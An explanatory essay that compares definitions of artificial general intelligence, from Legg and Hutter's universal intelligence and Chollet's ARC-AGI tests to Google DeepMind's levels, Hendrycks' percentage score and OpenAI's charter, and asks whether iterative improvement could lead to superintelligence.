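# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether iterative improvement could lead to superintelligence

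## What do AGI, superintelligence and iterative improvement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. People disagree over whether AGI already exists, and over whether AI could reach superintelligence by iterative improvement, in which many generations of systems each draw on earlier knowledge or systems. Both disagreements sharpened in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or soon would, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

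The two definitions are working ones, close to those in a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI with superhuman abilities in virtually every domain people care about. The second definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman at only one thing. Breadth and level of ability are separate scales. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made this point to Musser by contrasting the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Other writers set the bar for either term higher or lower.

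### From a research label to a company goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and fully automated arms production could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy, and he used the term for the kind of AI that could run such production. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the job wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people.

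Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil then favoured. Goertzel disliked it because it made everything else "weak AI", which seemed the wrong label for IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), distinguished the field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.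 Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after he had adopted the name.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a criticism of the AI field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted it because they thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else. She points out that the supposedly narrow work on games later helped to advance AI.

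The goal of building AGI was once barely respectable. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked of building real thinking machines. As late as August 2010, Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, hesitated on stage in San Francisco before saying "AGI", according to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website.

Meanwhile, the common definitions of AGI narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Mitchell told Scientific American that the definitions dropped physical tasks because robots proved so poor at handling objects. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and then only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

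Companies also adopted the term from researchers. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered OpenAI's new charter, which made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman and Sutskever said in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company later created a new legal structure, in particular because it needed to raise more capital to build AGI.

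AGI became a term in OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates. On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

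### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

Each system in this dispute is built around a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first pre-train a network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm automatically adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model through post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable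 outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem, and penalises undesirable ones.

Running a trained model is called inference. It also uses computation, and using more can produce better answers. Reasoning models do this by generating intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final reply. After training a model once, the developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Gubrud remarked in 1997 that copying such a machine would not take a 20-year education.

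A model on its own only produces outputs. To make it do work, developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act (Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding"). A harness may include a web browser, a store of notes, and a loop that feeds the result of each step back to the model before the next. The model and harness together form an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Harnesses make a large difference to results. Huxiu reports that scores on one set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface, so a claim that a model can or cannot do a task is incomplete without a description of the harness.

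In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd disagreed with people who conclude that the intelligence is already there and only the right harness is missing. He was writing about the models that preceded GPT-6, and some of their gaps looked to him like gaps in raw skill. He also argued that if nobody has built the right harness yet, nobody has built AGI.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring them. The score measures how often a system succeeded on those tasks under those conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between such scores and performance in real use. Many benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and sometimes the questions have leaked into the training data, so a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Exams designed for people have a further problem, which Mitchell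 described to Scientific American. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many related things, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Engineers also use the word loosely for the chips. Compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory that doubles its computation and halves the operations it needs for a given result quadruples its effective compute.

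Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three yearly factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together that makes

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The inputs are much less certain than the multiplication. The same authors cite a newer estimate that puts the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year, and this change alone would double the product to 22.5.

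Effective compute is an input, and it does not translate into ability at any known fixed rate. If each step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or anything in between.

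### Three senses of iterative improvement

In the most ordinary sense, iterative improvement means that people build better models year by year, using what they learned from the last ones, as in any branch of engineering. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most current models.

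AI can also help the people who do the work. Programmers write code with AI assistants, and Bengio and colleagues cite some studies of earlier tools in which developers finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. Developers train new models partly on synthetic data, which existing models generate. In distillation, they train a "student" model directly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can spread ability using relatively little computing power, but it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing ones, since the teacher must already be better than the student. AI systems that search for better algorithms contribute more directly. Genewein and colleagues mention one that found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that accounts for much of the computation in training a model. People still decide which problem such a system works on and what to do with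 the answer.

In the third sense, AI systems would do all the work without people, proposing the ideas, writing the code, running the experiments, judging the results and training their successor. Todd borrows two milestones towards this from AI Futures, a forecasting group. An Automated Coder could replace the entire software staff of an AGI project, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could take over all of its research. He also offers a rough test, which is that AI has automated the research if giving up its AI would slow the company's progress more than firing all its human researchers.

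Recursive self-improvement is iterative improvement in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, from assisting people to full automation. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that might follow. Arguments about superintelligence often confuse iterative improvement, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, we would expect benchmark scores to rise even if people with growing budgets did all the work without AI. If a programmer finishes sooner with an AI assistant, that is evidence that AI helps, but the next generation of AI may help no more than this one.

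### Why the starting line matters

Gubrud's paper introducing the term "artificial general intelligence" also linked it to iterative improvement. He wrote that AI systems with human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement, and he connected this with the "technological singularity", a point beyond which technical progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee its results. The mathematician I. J. Good had published a similar argument in 1965. In outline, the argument is that people can build a human-level AI, which can do what people do, including building AI. It can therefore build a better AI, which can build a better one still.

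"Human level" occurs twice in that argument and has to mean the same thing both times. Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. But the median human cannot do AI research, and "most" tasks need not include it, so a system could qualify as AGI and contribute nothing to building its successor. Conversely, Todd thinks AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, in which case the loop would start without AGI.

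Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Gubrud thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it. This reply is reasonable and may well be right, but it changes the premise. The argument now depends on speed, the number of copies and particular superhuman skills, and very little on reaching human level as such.

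Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and on a scale of ability it is. Todd gives a reason to draw a line there anyway, which is that AI below that level remains a tool for workers, while AI above it is more like additional workers. For AI research, the relevant level is that of AI researchers, not the median person. Even that level rises as better tools make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it, so they measure AGI against the individual abilities of people today. Anyone who argues that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence must likewise specify which humans, with which tools, at which tasks and how reliably.

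## What would a system have to do to count as AGI?

Five definitions cover most of the proposed meanings of AGI: a mathematical formula from 2007, François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficient learning, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, a percentage score from October 2025, and the definition in OpenAI's charter. They differ in whom they compare a system with, and some set no threshold for counting as AGI.

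### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", also helped write an early formal definition of machine intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't refer to humans because Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots.

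An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. One example is a game with two coins, in which the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

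The formula adds up an agent's rewards across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is universal intelligence, and π is the agent.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
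- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about a thousandth of that weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score stays between 0 and 1 even though the sum has infinitely many terms.

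Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

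The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess machine Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in one environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity the program can use. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

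Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that describes the environment, and ruling out every shorter candidate requires running it. Some candidates never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A search can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions without ever proving it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

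Legg and Hutter do not consider this a fault in a definition, and they compare it to randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Any definition of AGI that consists of a list of tests carries the same risk.

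A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would carry a large weight and Deep Blue would rise in the ranking. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of language can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, so the weights would need another justification.

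Legg and Hutter also do not say what score on their formula would count as AGI. They are unsure where a person would come on the scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses. Researchers still use the idea to explain what they mean by progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe it as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, which they do not try to calculate.

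### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that human minds, like human bodies, are general only within a limited range. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, and people who easily navigate two-dimensional puzzles struggle badly with four-dimensional ones. A measure of intelligence therefore needs to specify a range of tasks, and he thinks the human range is the only one researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way.

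He also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy skill at a known task by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Neither shows that the system could cope with a task for which nobody had prepared it. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

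intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the system reaches on a task, and value is the importance the tester gives to the task. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the practice examples also handles the real test, and it rises as the real test requires more that the practice examples did not supply. Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning.

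Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.9. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 0.2 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the first scores five times as high, although a test of skill alone would show no difference.

Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his formula exactly either. He leaves out the computation, time and energy a system uses, but notes that other versions could include them.

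### The ARC-AGI tests

As a practical substitute, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it hits an obstacle and then turn it. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has three attempts to get every cell right. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

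Each feature of the design corresponds to a term in the formula. The puzzles need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and basic geometry, so language and schooling give no advantage. The small number of examples limits experience. Every puzzle is different, and a private set of puzzles prevents developers from writing the solutions into their programs.

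The design had weaknesses. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, and the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, concluded that such searches might solve nearly half the puzzles without the abstract reasoning the test was meant to measure. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. The score ignored cost, so the more expensive run simply counted as better.

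ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several interacting rules in one puzzle. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two people solved. About 75% of human attempts at the final puzzles succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also publishes the cost per puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the foundation considers cost the most directly comparable measure of efficiency for people and machines. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and four competition teams had passed 85% by December 2026.

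Preparation for the test remained a problem. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes frontier models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct number codes for ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much that training raised the score. Chollet's formula counts such training in its denominator, but the test score doesn't account for it.

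ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. If people typically finish a level in 10 actions and the system takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100, and the scoring rule squares this to give 1%. Taking twice as many actions as people gives 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matched people on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score

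(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%.

The rules also limit how much a system can gain by beating the human figure on a level. A system beats the whole test if, on average, it matches human efficiency across private games it has never seen.

Ten members of the public try each game, and the Foundation requires at least two of them to finish it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player, who does better than the typical player overall. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, although the leaderboard shows its cost separately.

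Models scored below 1% when the test was released, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Even a perfect score would not meet the Foundation's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, because the games sample a small part of that range. The Foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people and replaces the tests as models improve, so failing a test is better evidence against AGI than passing one is for it.

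There is also some doubt about what a solved puzzle shows. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that gives the right answer has learned the underlying rule well enough to reuse it in closely related problems. Chollet himself acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg also co-wrote, replaced a single threshold for AGI with a scale. The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scale to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars.

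*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists six levels. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", is below the threshold for Level 2. Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile, and Level 4, "Virtuoso", the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform everyone.

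Each level has a narrow and a general version. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo is Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI. The scheme grades autonomy separately, so a system can be highly capable while people still direct its work.

Level 2 compares a system with skilled adults, so it is a stricter standard than the working definition of AGI in *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the median human. To reach Level 2 on a translation task, for example, a system would have to match the median person who can translate, a skill the median human lacks.

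The scheme is still too imprecise to classify borderline systems. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on four of ten tasks, falls between the 50th and the 90th on another four, and falls below the 50th on the remaining two. It is Competent if "most" means more than half the tasks, but only Emerging if "most" means nine out of ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. Morris and colleagues left the necessary benchmarks to future work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme classes systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality instead.

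*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that Morris and Legg co-wrote, begins to fill that gap by dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

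Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers had not seen. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The system would receive a percentile for each of the ten faculties, equal to the share of the sample it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

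Burnell and colleagues deliberately give no total score. A system with a low percentile on even one faculty would lack the generality of human intelligence, whatever its other results. The human sample sets a lower bar than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale, so a system could beat the median on every faculty and still fall short of Level 2 in professional work. The framework is still mostly a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

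### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. The paper also produces a total score. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results using factor analysis. This method identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, and narrow abilities combine into broader ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad domains a maximum of 10 percentage points, which they divide among narrower abilities. GPT-5's 7 points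 for reasoning, for instance, consist of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding other people's mental states, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adapting to unstated rules.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
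| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
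| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (100 = AGI)** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are dated and cover only two models, but they show that the total can rise while a weakness remains. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall without improving in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that comparison is right, adding the domain scores is a poor way to combine them. Using the lowest domain score instead would give both models zero.

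The equal weights are also a choice, which the authors acknowledge they made to reward breadth. The theory doesn't imply that auditory processing is exactly as important as reasoning. A full score would also require mastery of every domain, which is more than most educated adults could show. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and its examples are specific to English. It specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. However, this also means that two graders can give the same system different totals.

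Researchers also disagree about how to score systems that use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system gives a false impression of generality when it uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as holding a whole project in its working memory because it cannot store anything for longer. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose the parts and users never use the model on its own. They concede that a history test then measures the ability to search the internet and is a poor measure of memory. A model with a good file of notes might therefore fail at long-term memory under the first approach and pass under the second.

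### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, how a system thinks or learns is irrelevant, and a weak memory matters only if it makes the work worse. The wording does not exclude physical work, which Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues all leave out, so the charter's test is broader than theirs in this respect.

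"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out an assistant that needs a person to check each step, and "outperform" is stricter than "match". But the charter does not specify whether the humans are average workers or the best in each field, and "most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has six desk occupations and four physical ones, and the physical ones account for 60% of working hours. A system that outperformed people in all six desk occupations would meet the definition if "most" refers to occupations, but not if it refers to hours.

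The value of work also changes once AI can do it. If a system translates documents for almost nothing, the price of translation falls, and translation becomes a smaller share of all economically valuable work. The work that people still do better can then remain a large share of the total, even as the system takes over more tasks. A usable version of the definition would have to specify a date and use the list of work and its value as of that date.

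The charter includes no test for AGI. OpenAI has since built GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that fits the definition more closely than any puzzle does. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Even a good result would cover only the sampled tasks, and a system that can complete separate tasks may not be able to do a whole job.

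Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI in general, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being intelligent. The objection is fair against the threshold of $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. It is weaker against OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work. The charter's weakness is that nobody has specified how to measure whether a system does.

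| Definition | Comparison group | Tasks | Rule for passing | Does it yield a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | Every environment that a computer could simulate | None | In theory, but nobody can compute it exactly |
| Efficiency of acquiring skills (Chollet) and ARC-AGI-3 (the ARC Prize Foundation) | Human learners; in ARC-AGI-3, people who completed the level | Any skill that a human can acquire; ARC-AGI-3 samples abstract games | Learn as efficiently as a human; in ARC-AGI-3, match human action counts in unseen games | Nobody can compute the formula exactly; ARC-AGI-3 gives 0 to 100% |
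| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Skilled adults; everyone at Level 5 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile on most tasks, or better than all humans | A level from 0 to 5, with no fixed set of tests |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | No single pass mark | Ten percentiles and no total |
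| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | 100% | Yes, 0 to 100% |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, not further specified | Economically valuable work | Outperform humans at most of it, with high autonomy | No |

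## Why does the term AGI stay vague, and does that matter?

To decide whether a system is AGI, someone has to choose which people to compare it with, which tasks to count, how often it must succeed, what tools and how much time each side gets, and how to combine the system's strengths and weaknesses. One-sentence definitions usually settle only one or two of these. Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine is conscious.

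### The choices behind the word

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the definitions OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use could each refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected one or an average. The difference is large for skills that most people lack, such as translation. Todd prefers to compare systems with specialists, because employers do not hire people at random. Requiring a system to match the best person at every task is a much stricter standard, since no single human could meet it.

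It is just as unclear which tasks AGI must be able to do. Google's definition covers "most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft has described AGI as often meaning human performance at all tasks, which would include physical work such as plumbing. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a more definite rule for what he calls transformative AI. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and AI counts as transformative once agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This sets a specific threshold in place of "most", but leaves open how long the agent has to keep the job.

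Whether an AI can outperform people at some jobs also depends on what society allows it to do. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI cannot outperform a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think it should not. They conclude that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. That is right about whole jobs but less convincing about parts of jobs, such as designing the experiment, because a laboratory can test a system on those.

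Definitions of AGI rarely mention reliability, although it can greatly change the result. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step job only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. People make mistakes too, so a fair test would also need the human success rate.

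Human ability in turn depends on equipment. One of Todd's readers said that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with the software Mathematica. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point (linkpost)*, asked when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could also say that people had the ability in the Stone Age and lacked only the right surroundings, or that they still lack it, since nobody alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working plan. A test that gives a model one attempt and no tools applies this last standard.

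### One profile, three verdicts

Suppose that testers score a system on ten abilities, with 100 for matching the people they have chosen as the comparison. The system gets

200, 200, 160, 150, 120, 100, 100, 80, 50 and 20.

This is a jagged profile, superhuman on some abilities and below human level on others. The testers want a single number, and they have agreed that 100 or more counts as AGI.

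| Rule | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the ten scores (1,180) and divide by 10 | 118 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 99 | Nearly passes |
| Weakest ability | Take the lowest score | 20 | Fails |

With the average, the two scores of 200 easily make up for the 20. The geometric mean penalises weaknesses more heavily. If the 20 fell to 0, the geometric mean would be 0, while the average would fall only to 116. But developers can still raise the geometric mean without fixing a weakness. Doubling any one score raises it by about 7%, so they could bring the system up to 106 by improving either the 20 to 40 or a 200 to 400.

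The result changes under other rules. Seven of the ten scores reach 100, so the system passes if AGI means human level at "most" abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra credit for superhuman performance in their percentage score. If the testers do the same by capping each score at 100, the average drops to 85 and the system fails.

The right rule depends on how the system is used. An average is reasonable where people can fill the gaps, as they do when working with an AI assistant. If a system has to do a job alone and the job needs all ten abilities, its weakest ability matters most.

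### Is the term undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that one-sentence definitions fail for structural reasons that no improvement in AI will remove. "Human-level intelligence" has no fixed comparison group or list of tasks, and humans are not fully general anyway. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because some mathematical problems have no algorithm that solves every case. If the definition covers only some problems, its meaning depends on which ones. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data, with each pattern weighted equally. One method can beat another only on a particular range of tasks.

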